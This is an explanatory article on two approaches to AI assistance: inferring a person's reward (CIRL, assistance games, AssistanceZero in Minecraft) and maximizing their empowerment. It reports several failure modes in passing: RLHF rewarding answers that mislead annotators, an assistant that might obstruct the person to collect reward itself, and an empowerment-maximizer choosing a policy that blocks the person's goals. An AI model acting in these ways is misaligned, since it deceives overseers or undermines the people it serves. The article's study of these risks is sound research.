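# Maximizing a Person's Control or Inferring Their Reward: Two Approaches to AI Assistance

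## What problem do the two approaches try to solve?

An AI assistant often has to act before it knows what the person it helps wants, because people rarely spell out their goals in advance. The assistant may be a robot in someone's home, a copilot in a flight simulator or a program that completes code. Researchers have developed two main approaches to this problem. In reward inference, the assistant uses the person's behaviour to estimate their reward function, a numerical score of how good each outcome is for them, and acts on that estimate. In the other approach, the assistant acts to increase the person's empowerment, roughly the range of things they can bring about, without trying to infer their goal.

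*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through door C. A robot that relies on inference watches the person, wrongly concludes that the goal is B, and opens B. A robot that relies on empowerment does not guess the goal. It works out which doors would give the person more options, and opens B and C. It leaves A shut because the person does not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

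The second robot succeeds without learning that the goal was C, but it opens one door the person has no use for, and it needs to know a fair amount about the person's body and the building. A robot that inferred the goal correctly would have opened only C. Du and colleagues trace wrong inferences to two sources. The human model, meaning the assistant's assumptions about how a person's goals and abilities produce their actions, may be misspecified, so that it doesn't include the way the person actually acts. The true goal may also be missing from the goals the assistant considers.

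### States, actions, rewards and information

Both approaches describe the world in terms of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as where the person stands and which doors are open. An action a is something the person or the assistant can do in that state, after which the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s.

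Each step brings a reward r. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the process starts in s]

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the same sum when the first move is a and the policy takes over afterwards.

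Real people make mistakes, and an assistant that assumed flawless behaviour would rule out the true goal for good after a single misstep. Models of behaviour therefore often assume a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summed over all available actions a′

Suppose a step towards door C has value 1 for the person and a step towards B has value 0. With β = 0, the person steps at random. With β = 1, they step towards C about 73% of the time, and with β = 5, more than 99% of the time. When β is larger, the person makes fewer mistakes, and the assistant can infer more about the goal from each step it observes.

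Empowerment needs one further idea, from information theory. The entropy H(X) of an uncertain quantity X measures, in bits, how uncertain it is; a fair coin has 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowledge of X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose a lift serves two floors and has two buttons, and a passenger presses each button half the time. If the lift always obeys, the mutual information between button and floor is 1 bit. If the lift goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the buttons are disconnected, the mutual information is 0.

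### The two objectives

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a formulation called CIRL, in which the reward at each step is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). It depends on the state s, the actions of the human (H) and the robot (R), and parameters θ that represent what the person wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. Both then act at each step and receive the same reward. The robot can learn about θ from the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a more recent statement of the game, describes this learning as a belief over candidate goals that the robot revises each time the person moves. Deciding how to act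 on such a belief is a hard planning problem.

The robot and the person share the same reward, which is the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who makes coffee in the morning. The robot should learn that this person wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. Its objective is always the person's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes.

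Empowerment is the largest mutual information achievable between a person's actions and the later state of the world:

𝓔(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where the maximum is over all ways of choosing A

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. The formula contains neither θ nor any reward. Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the person could do from their current state, whatever they go on to do. A passenger who always presses the same lift button produces no mutual information, because their choice never varies, but their empowerment in a working lift is still 1 bit. In large or noisy environments, empowerment takes so much computation that assistants have to estimate it.

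In a deterministic world, where every action has exactly one result, a person's empowerment can be calculated by counting the states they can reach. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the short derivation. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left to maximize. This entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, so a person who can reach n distinct states has log₂(n) bits of empowerment. For example, 4 states give 2 bits and 8 states give 3.

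Applied to the four doors, with the spot where the person already stands counted as one of the reachable places, the rule gives these figures:

| Doors open | Places the person can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 bits |
| B | 2 | 1 bit |
| B and C | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| All four | 3 | 1.58 bits |

Once B and C are open, opening A or D adds nothing to the score, so the robot leaves them shut. This result depends on what the description of the state includes. If it recorded which door the person had walked through, C and D would lead to different states, and opening D would raise the score.

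The number of available actions is also a poor guide to empowerment. In the grid mazes that Salge and colleagues describe, a walker always has five actions: moving in one of four directions or standing still. In open space these lead to five different cells, so one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, so the walker can reach only three cells and its empowerment drops to 1.58 bits.

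### Where the two ideas came from

Researchers studied assistance games before the term existed. Fern and colleagues published a first version of the model in 2007, and *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person picks a goal at the start from a finite set. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant, which may pass on its turn, tries to maximize the person's expected total reward. The person's policy need not be optimal in any sense.

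*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) describes a test problem called the "doorman domain", in which a person crosses a grid of rooms and a robot assistant saves them effort by opening the right doors ahead of them. The paper also lists strategies for an assistant that is unsure of the person's goal. It can ask, help with the most likely goals, or take actions that help with many possible goals. The last strategy resembles empowerment, but Fern and Tadepalli worked with expected reward and did not measure control.

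In the hidden-goal model, the person is part of the environment, with a fixed pattern of behaviour for the assistant to interpret. CIRL, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes the person a player in the game, who may accept a little less reward now to show the robot what they want. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) groups both models under the name "assistance games" and extends the approach to the much larger problem of helping someone build a house in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals where earlier work had fewer than 20.

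Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in the 2005 paper *Empowerment* as a general-purpose measure of how favourable a situation is for an organism or a robot, not as a way to assist anyone. They wanted to spare designers from inventing a new measure for every task. They noticed that more sugar around a bacterium, higher rank in a group of chimpanzees and more money in a bank account all bring more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, on average goes with a better position. Klyubin and colleagues went further by counting only influence that the agent can itself perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never senses the effect, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron firing.

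Work on computer games extended the idea from an agent's own control to someone else's. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton designed a computer-controlled companion to support a human player without a script for each situation. According to Du and colleagues, the method combined the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment and the companion's influence on the player. A follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), expected the companion to behave sensibly in any game where progress towards the goal also gives the player more options, which it took to be most games. The same paper then had characters minimise the player's empowerment, to produce more believable enemies.

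In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed replacing Asimov's three laws of robotics with empowerment, and used the person's influence on the robot instead of the robot's influence on the person. Du and colleagues considered both proposals largely conceptual. They treated assistance as a learning problem in which the person's empowerment is part of the robot's reward, and tested this approach with volunteers. To their knowledge, no one had successfully used the idea to assist real people before.

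### More reward, or more say

The objective that gives a person more reward may not be the one that leaves them more in control. Du and colleagues describe someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could push the objects aside so the person can walk through, or it could pick the person up and carry them. The person reaches the far end either way, so a reward function that scores only arrival rates the two equally. But walking lets the person stop halfway or turn back, while being carried leaves those decisions to the robot.

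A person's empowerment can also be high when they can't reach any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, using a small deterministic world in which the person has three steps and one of four possible goals. Under one robot policy, the person can reach any of the four. Under the other, the robot blocks all four and lets the person flip seven switches that don't affect the goals. The paper's version of empowerment counts whole histories instead of final states. With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step (flip one of the seven, or none), which makes 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of four at one of three moments, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized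 this score would choose the second policy, and the person would never get what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed this world to separate empowerment from the ability to reach goals, so the large gap doesn't indicate how common such cases are in ordinary settings.

A high score under either approach does not show who is in charge. Empowerment measures influence that a person could exercise, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that none of the measures they compare captures the control a person actually exerted. An assistance game can in principle account for a person's wish to stay in charge. Because the reward in CIRL depends on both players' actions, the reward parameter θ could encode that this person would rather walk down the hallway than be carried. But the designer has to include that possibility among the reward functions the robot considers, and simple reward functions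 tend to omit it. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, a correct block earns the same reward whether the player or the assistant places it, so the reward leaves out any satisfaction the player takes in building the house.

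## How does an assistant that infers reward decide what to do?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) turns assistance into a planning problem in which the person's reward is a hidden part of the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple, a list of its components:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

As before, S is the set of states, R is the shared reward and γ is the discount factor. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot, and T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the person takes action aᴴ and the robot takes action aᴿ. Θ is the set of reward parameters θ the person might have, and P₀ is the starting distribution over states and parameters.

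At each step both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The robot's policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions, but not on θ or the rewards, so once the game has started, the person's actions are the robot's only evidence about θ. Because both players receive the same reward, teaching and learning are each worthwhile whenever they raise the total reward, and the designer doesn't have to reward them separately.

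Finding the best pair of policies for two players with different private information is extremely hard in general, and the standard algorithms take doubly exponential time. In CIRL, however, the only private information is θ, which the person learns at the start and which never changes. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both of them see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule specifying an action for each possible θ. The person applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from the resulting action.

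The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden and the decision-maker acts on a belief about it. The full state is the pair (s, θ), so a game with 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ has 1,000 full states. Since everyone can see s, only θ is uncertain, and at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief about θ. A planner can then treat the world state and the belief as one larger state. An action may be good because it changes the world, the belief, or both.

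The reduced problem can still be very large. If the person has 5 actions and 10 possible reward parameters, the coordinator must choose among 5¹⁰ rules at every step, or nearly 10 million. The reduction also assumes that someone can program the person as well as the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible. A more practical method is to assume a fixed model of the person's behavior and find the robot's best response to it, which leaves the robot as the only decision-maker.

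### Updating the belief

The human model gives the probability of each action under each candidate θ. When the robot sees the person take action aᴴ, Bayes' rule combines that probability with the old belief b:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(aᴴ | s, θ)

Suppose the robot considers two goals, X and Y, equally likely. The person can choose between two actions, one suited to each goal. An action has value 1 under the goal it suits and 0 under the other. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses the action that suits X with probability eᵝ / (eᵝ + 1) if they want X and 1 / (eᵝ + 1) if they want Y. The first probability is eᵝ times the second, so each time the robot sees the person choose this action, it multiplies the odds of X over Y by eᵝ.

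With β = 1, one action that suits X raises the odds of X from 1 to 2.72, a belief of 0.73. A second raises the belief to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. An action that suits Y divides the odds by the same factor, so one mistake cancels one correct step and the robot never rules X out. With β = 5, a single action that suits X raises the belief to 0.99, which is overconfident if the person makes more mistakes than β = 5 implies. An action that is equally likely under both goals does not change the belief.

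### Why the person may choose to teach

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming that they act as well as possible on their own. In CIRL, the person knows that the robot will act on what it sees, so they may give up a little reward to show it what they want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a small game in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

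Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth a little more. An expert who considers only their own turn makes two staples and earns 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each, they earn 1, but the robot infers that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own turn but gains about 4 on the robot's.

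The same comparison shows exactly when teaching is worthwhile. For θ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total reward of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each item leads to 51. One of each is therefore better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry it stays better until θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.554. The expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, so at other values in this range the person does better by departing from expert behaviour, even though the robot expects it.

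Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid, and then the robot acted alone from a random starting position. In one example, the expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was but little else. An instructive demonstrator, which planned for the robot's learning, also visited the other good area. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. An algorithm played the person, so the experiment did not test how much real people teach in this way.

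CIRL also assumes that the person already knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its game, a robot helps someone choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and the person learns what they like from the rewards they receive. The person may make an early choice just to try an option, so a robot that treats every choice as a preference can misjudge what they like.

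### A fixed estimate or continuing uncertainty

A designer can also separate inference from action, first fitting a reward function to recorded behaviour and then building a system that maximizes it. The retrospective essay *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* describes a naive plan for aligning AI in general this way. Researchers would take a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, infer from it a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI to maximize that function. Once the second stage begins, the system treats its estimate of the reward as the truth, and nothing the person does can correct that estimate. CIRL was partly a response to the problems with this plan.

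Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* explains that a robot can learn a good deal about people's preferences from how they have arranged a place where they have lived for some time. But if the robot fits a reward function to that arrangement and simply maximizes it, the robot will strongly prefer to leave everything as it is. Shah instead has the robot maximize a reward function that only the person knows. The robot starts with a belief about that function inferred from the arrangement, and can revise it through later interaction.

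Shah, Pedro Freire and other colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In assistance, the robot plans its actions and its learning together, so it can account for the fact that it will know more later. Asking a question can therefore be worthwhile even when the robot already has a best guess.

For example, suppose a robot gains 1 if it helps with the right one of two goals and loses 1 if it helps with the wrong one. It can also ask the person, who answers truthfully, at a cost of 0.1. With the beliefs calculated above for β = 1, its options compare as follows:

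| Consistent actions seen | Belief in the likelier goal | Expected reward if it acts now | Expected reward if it asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The robot should ask until it has seen three consistent actions, and then help without asking. A system that has replaced its belief with a single estimate can't compare asking with helping right away, because under that estimate an answer would add no information.

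Waiting can help for the same reason. If the robot can't ask and the goals are equally likely, helping immediately gives an expected reward of 0. If it first watches the person take one action, the expected reward rises to 0.46, or 0.42 after one step of discounting at γ = 0.9. The robot can also start with work that suits many goals. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant can dig a foundation with little knowledge of the house, but needs specific information to add the final decorations.

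Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots on the responses that human annotators prefer. They argue that RLHF discourages chatbots from asking for clarification or hedging, because annotators rate single responses, and that it rewards misleading answers that fool the annotator. In an assistance game, the score depends on whether the person's goal is met over the whole interaction.

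### A building task with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

These advantages have little practical use if nobody can compute the robot's policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether it can be computed in their Minecraft game, which is played in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A player has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. The reward is 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

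The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The assistant trained this way could build a house when it knew the plan, but it learned almost nothing about how to help when it didn't. The reward signal was too noisy because it also depended on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about the house often lost a point. Early in training, the assistant learned most clearly that placing or breaking blocks usually loses reward, so it ended up doing next to nothing.

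One attempted fix was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. This made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each move. This search requires knowing what state each move leads to and what reward it brings. In an assistance game, both depend on the person's next action and their goal, which the assistant can't see.

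AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs. The first two, which come from AlphaZero, are a proposed policy and an estimate of the value of the current situation. The other two are a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house, and a prediction of what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate the future. During training, the assistant plays many games with a simulated person. The algorithm then adjusts the policy towards the moves the search selected, the value estimate towards the reward that followed, and the two predictions towards the actual house and the person's actual actions.

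When helping a simulated person who imitated human players, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house on average and AssistanceZero built 27%. The simulated person needed 200 actions alone, 191 with the best PPO assistant, and 158 with AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search after training and used only the network's proposed policy, so its advantage over PPO must come from training rather than extra computation during play.

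The assistant also needs a realistic model of a person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight human models with the recordings. The models that only maximized reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast, finishing about 96% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for the human players. Models that only imitated people predicted single actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The model the researchers chose combines imitation with search and finished 44% in five minutes.

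They used that human model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants modeled on common ways of building AI systems. Like a code-completion tool, the pretrained assistant predicts what the person will do next and acts when its confidence is high. The fine-tuned assistant starts from the same network and is then trained to copy an experienced human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
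|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The main gain is that the person takes about a quarter fewer actions; the difference in how much of the house gets built is within the margin of error. The comparison favours AssistanceZero, however, because it had trained with the same simulated person used in the test, while the fine-tuned assistant had only the nine recorded sessions with a human helper to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues left out full RLHF because a second player makes it hard to apply and because annotators would struggle to judge single moves, more than half of which are just steps from one place to another.

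A study with real players addressed the first of these concerns. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On average, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 and the human at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero showed several behaviours that had not been explicitly programmed. For instance, when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other blocks that shared the mistake.

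Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the same method could train chatbots. One language model would play a person with a task, another would learn to help over the whole conversation, and a third would judge whether the task was done. They have not yet tested this, and the method would rely on a language model's judgement instead of a precise count of correct blocks.

### Guarantees and exact solutions

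AssistanceZero works well in practice, but nobody has proved how close it comes to the best possible play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove such a result for a simpler game with many rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, and the assistant can learn from it, which it can't do in the original CIRL game. They start with no agreed code for what the person's actions mean, so they have to develop one as they play.

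Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant. They define α-assistance regret as

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward actually earned)

If this quantity grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Their algorithms achieve this with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best fixed pair would earn 0.8 per round, the person and the assistant are sure to approach an average of at least 0.51.

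The difficulty is the number of possible pairs. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid checking them all because the problem has diminishing returns. Once the assistant has a planned response to each of the person's actions, the person can pick whichever action leads to the best result under their current preference. Another action with a useful response adds less when the person already has good choices. This property, called submodularity, allows fast algorithms to come within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the optimum.

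Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger factor unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for many problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

The speed of learning depends on how well the two players coordinate. In the basic version, the person's algorithm rarely changes its plan and the assistant's algorithm adapts after each change. Regret then grows roughly as n^(3/4) over n rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code the person can use to announce a new plan, regret grows roughly as √n. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this reduces the average shortfall per round from about 0.1 to about 0.01. Both rates require the person to follow an algorithm too, which is a lot to ask of a real user. They also require that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on how the game goes.

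The factor of 1 − 1/e limits what algorithms can guarantee for every game of this kind, but particular games can be much easier. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games that a fast method solves exactly. In the paper's example, the person and then the robot each add one block to a stack of two. Under goal A, both new blocks belong at the side. Under goal B, one belongs at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1, and each misplaced block loses 1.

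In this task, a robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can fail to help a person who wants A. A side block is the only good move for someone who wants A, but one of two equally good moves for someone who wants B, so seeing one at most doubles the odds of A. If the robot's initial belief in A is 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33, and the robot puts a block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot infers B and completes that. Whenever the initial belief in A is below one third, a person who wants A has no way to get it. A higher β doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes flawless choices.

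The robot can solve this by assuming that the person takes its inferences into account. Suppose the person expects a robot that reasons as above but chooses its block with some randomness (β = 1). If they want A, a side block is worth 0.68 to them on average and a top block −0.24. If they want B, a side block is worth 1.32 on average and a top block 1.76. A person who thinks ahead therefore signals A with a side block and B with a top block. A robot that expects these signals can identify the goal from one action, and the pair always completes the right structure.

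This method gives an optimal solution in games that the paper calls action-separable. In these games, each goal has signalling actions that it shares with no other goal, and signalling doesn't reduce the reward, so the pair earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Finding the solution takes about as long as planning for a known goal. The office-supplies game isn't action-separable, because the person sacrifices a little reward to teach the robot. The Minecraft game isn't either, because 20,000 actions can't provide a separate signal for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

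The method also depends on the person sending the signals. Someone who wants B and ignores the robot will start with a side block half the time, and the robot will then complete A. The paper acknowledges that earlier work raised such doubts, but argues that a robot that responds strongly to the person's actions leaves them more able to steer the outcome, whatever the robot believed at the start. In the block example, a person who understands the signals can get either structure, while they can get only B with the ordinary robot if its initial belief in A is low.

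## How does an assistant that maximizes empowerment decide what to do?

An assistant that maximizes empowerment keeps no belief about the person's goal. It scores each state by how much influence the person has there, and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that leads to states with high scores. In Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), the method of Du and colleagues, the assistant's reward is

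R(s) = R₀(s) + c × 𝓔(s)

Here 𝓔(s) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in state s. R₀ covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient c sets the weight on empowerment. Because the assistant maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards, it will spend a few steps moving an obstacle if that leaves the person with more options.

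R₀ can also contain a task. Du and colleagues tested AvE in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. They rewarded the copilot for landing at the right site and added empowerment as a bonus. The copilot could not see where the right site was.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

Information theory describes a communication channel by the probability of each output for each input. The channel's capacity is the most information a sender can reliably transmit per use. Empowerment treats the world around a person as a channel whose input is a sequence of actions and whose output is the final state. The person's empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the maximum mutual information between the action sequence and the final state. Finding this maximum means varying the probabilities of the action sequences while the channel stays fixed, as Salge,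 Glackin and Polani (2014) note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*.

Suppose a lift has a ground-floor button that always works and a top-floor button that works half the time and otherwise sends the lift to the ground floor. If a passenger presses each button half the time, the mutual information between button and floor is 0.311 bits. If they press the top-floor button 40% of the time, the mutual information rises to 0.322 bits. This is the highest value any mix of presses can give, so the passenger's empowerment is 0.322 bits.

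When the channel is known and small, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best mix of actions by repeatedly raising the probability of those whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome. In the lift, it shifts probability towards the ground-floor button until the outcomes of both buttons are equally far from the average.

The algorithm needs the probability of every end state for every action sequence. With 5 actions, there are about 10 million sequences of 10 steps and about 95 trillion of 20 steps, so the method fails in large worlds and over long horizons. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute".

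A shorter horizon takes less computation but leaves out more distant options. In the open part of a grid maze, a person can reach 5 cells within one step and 25 within three, so the score is 2.32 bits with a one-step horizon and 4.64 bits with a three-step horizon. With a one-step horizon, opening a door three steps away does not change the score until the person stands next to the door.

The definition above also assumes that the person chooses the whole action sequence in advance. Suppose the two buttons of a lift swap functions at random, and a display shows the current arrangement until the lift moves. A passenger who commits to a button before seeing the display has no influence over the floor, so the score is 0 bits. If they read the display first, they can choose either floor, and the score is 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that lets each action depend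 on what the person has seen so far. Empowerment measured this way is never lower than with fixed sequences.

In a continuous world, capacity can be infinite. If someone could place a cup on a table with perfect precision, its position could carry unlimited information. Noise makes the capacity finite, provided that the person's control effort is limited too. For movement in one direction with Gaussian noise, the capacity is

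½ log₂(1 + variance due to control / variance due to noise)

A ratio of 3 gives 1 bit, and a ratio of 15 gives 2. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends this to many directions. It treats the effect of small changes in the controls as proportional to their size and adds observation noise. A procedure called water-filling then divides a limited amount of control effort among the directions, giving more to those where it has a larger effect relative to the noise. Du and colleagues considered the existing methods for continuous worlds too slow for an assistant that learns while a person plays.

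### Estimates from random rollouts

The assistant can estimate empowerment with less computation by simulating many sequences of actions the person could take from the current state, then taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. Du and colleagues did this in a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and the assistant can move the blocks. They sampled 1,000 trajectories and counted the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. The method assumed that the person could step into any adjacent free cell, but the assistant had no information about their goal or policy.

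In a deterministic world, this count gives the exact empowerment if the sample includes every reachable state, and underestimates it if the sample misses some. In a noisy world, it can overestimate empowerment. If a lift's buttons do nothing and it goes to one of two floors at random, the rollouts end in two states, so the estimate is 1 bit, although the true empowerment is 0.

Counting doesn't work in continuous worlds, where almost every rollout ends in a slightly different state. Du and colleagues instead measure how far apart the end states are. In Lunar Lander, the program runs 10 random rollouts from the current state and computes the variance of the lander's final positions. This variance replaces 𝓔(s) in the reward. Since the player and the copilot steer the same lander, the variance reflects their combined control.

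To check the proxy, Du and colleagues compared it with the known empowerment of a pendulum. Both are highest when the pendulum stands upright, where a small push can send it either way, and comparatively low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. They left a rigorous study to later work, but the proxy was good enough to help real players.

The proxy relies on the noise being weak and equally strong everywhere. Suppose a person can drive a cart on either of two roads, and the variance of its final position has these sources:

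| Road | Variance due to control | Variance due to noise | Total variance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.16 bits |
| Windy | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.08 bits |

The proxy gives the windy road a higher score because final positions there are more scattered, even though the driver has much less influence over where the cart ends up. If both roads were equally noisy, the proxy would rank them correctly.

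Variance also measures how spread out the reachable points are rather than how many there are. If a person can reach only two points, 10 metres apart, and the rollouts reach them equally often, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If the person can instead reach eight points in a row, 1 metre apart, and the rollouts again reach them equally often, the variance is only 5.25 but the empowerment is 3 bits. An assistant that maximized variance would choose to give the person the two distant points.

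### Measuring choice from states alone

Both rollout estimates require a simulator and a list of the person's possible actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn just by watching. They propose three measures of another agent's choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.
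- Entropic choice is the entropy of the agent's state after n steps, given how the agent actually behaves.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the agent's next action. It equals one-step entropic choice when every action has one result and no two actions lead to the same state.

Suppose someone can walk into any of three rooms. If they visit all three equally often, their entropic choice is 1.58 bits. If they go to one room 80% of the time and to the others 10% each, it drops to 0.92 bits, and if they always go to the same room, it is 0. Discrete choice is the number of rooms with a positive probability, so it is 3 in the first two cases and 1 in the last. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, who takes every available action at least occasionally.

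The state includes the assistant's own position, so the assistant could raise the entropy by moving at random, without helping the other agent. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate entropic choice for a given sequence of the assistant's actions, so that variety in the assistant's own behaviour does not count towards it.

In small worlds, the assistant can estimate choice by recording how often each state follows another. These frequencies form a transition matrix, with a separate version for each position of the assistant. The assistant assumes it will stay where it is for n steps and multiplies the current state by the matrix n times to get the probability of each state n steps later. Discrete choice is the number of states with positive probability, and entropic choice is the entropy of the distribution.

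For larger worlds, Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that a neural network could estimate immediate choice by learning the other agent's policy from observation. But in their foraging and tag games, they computed immediate choice directly from the simulated agent's policy. Those experiments therefore tested the objective, but not whether an assistant can estimate it from observation.

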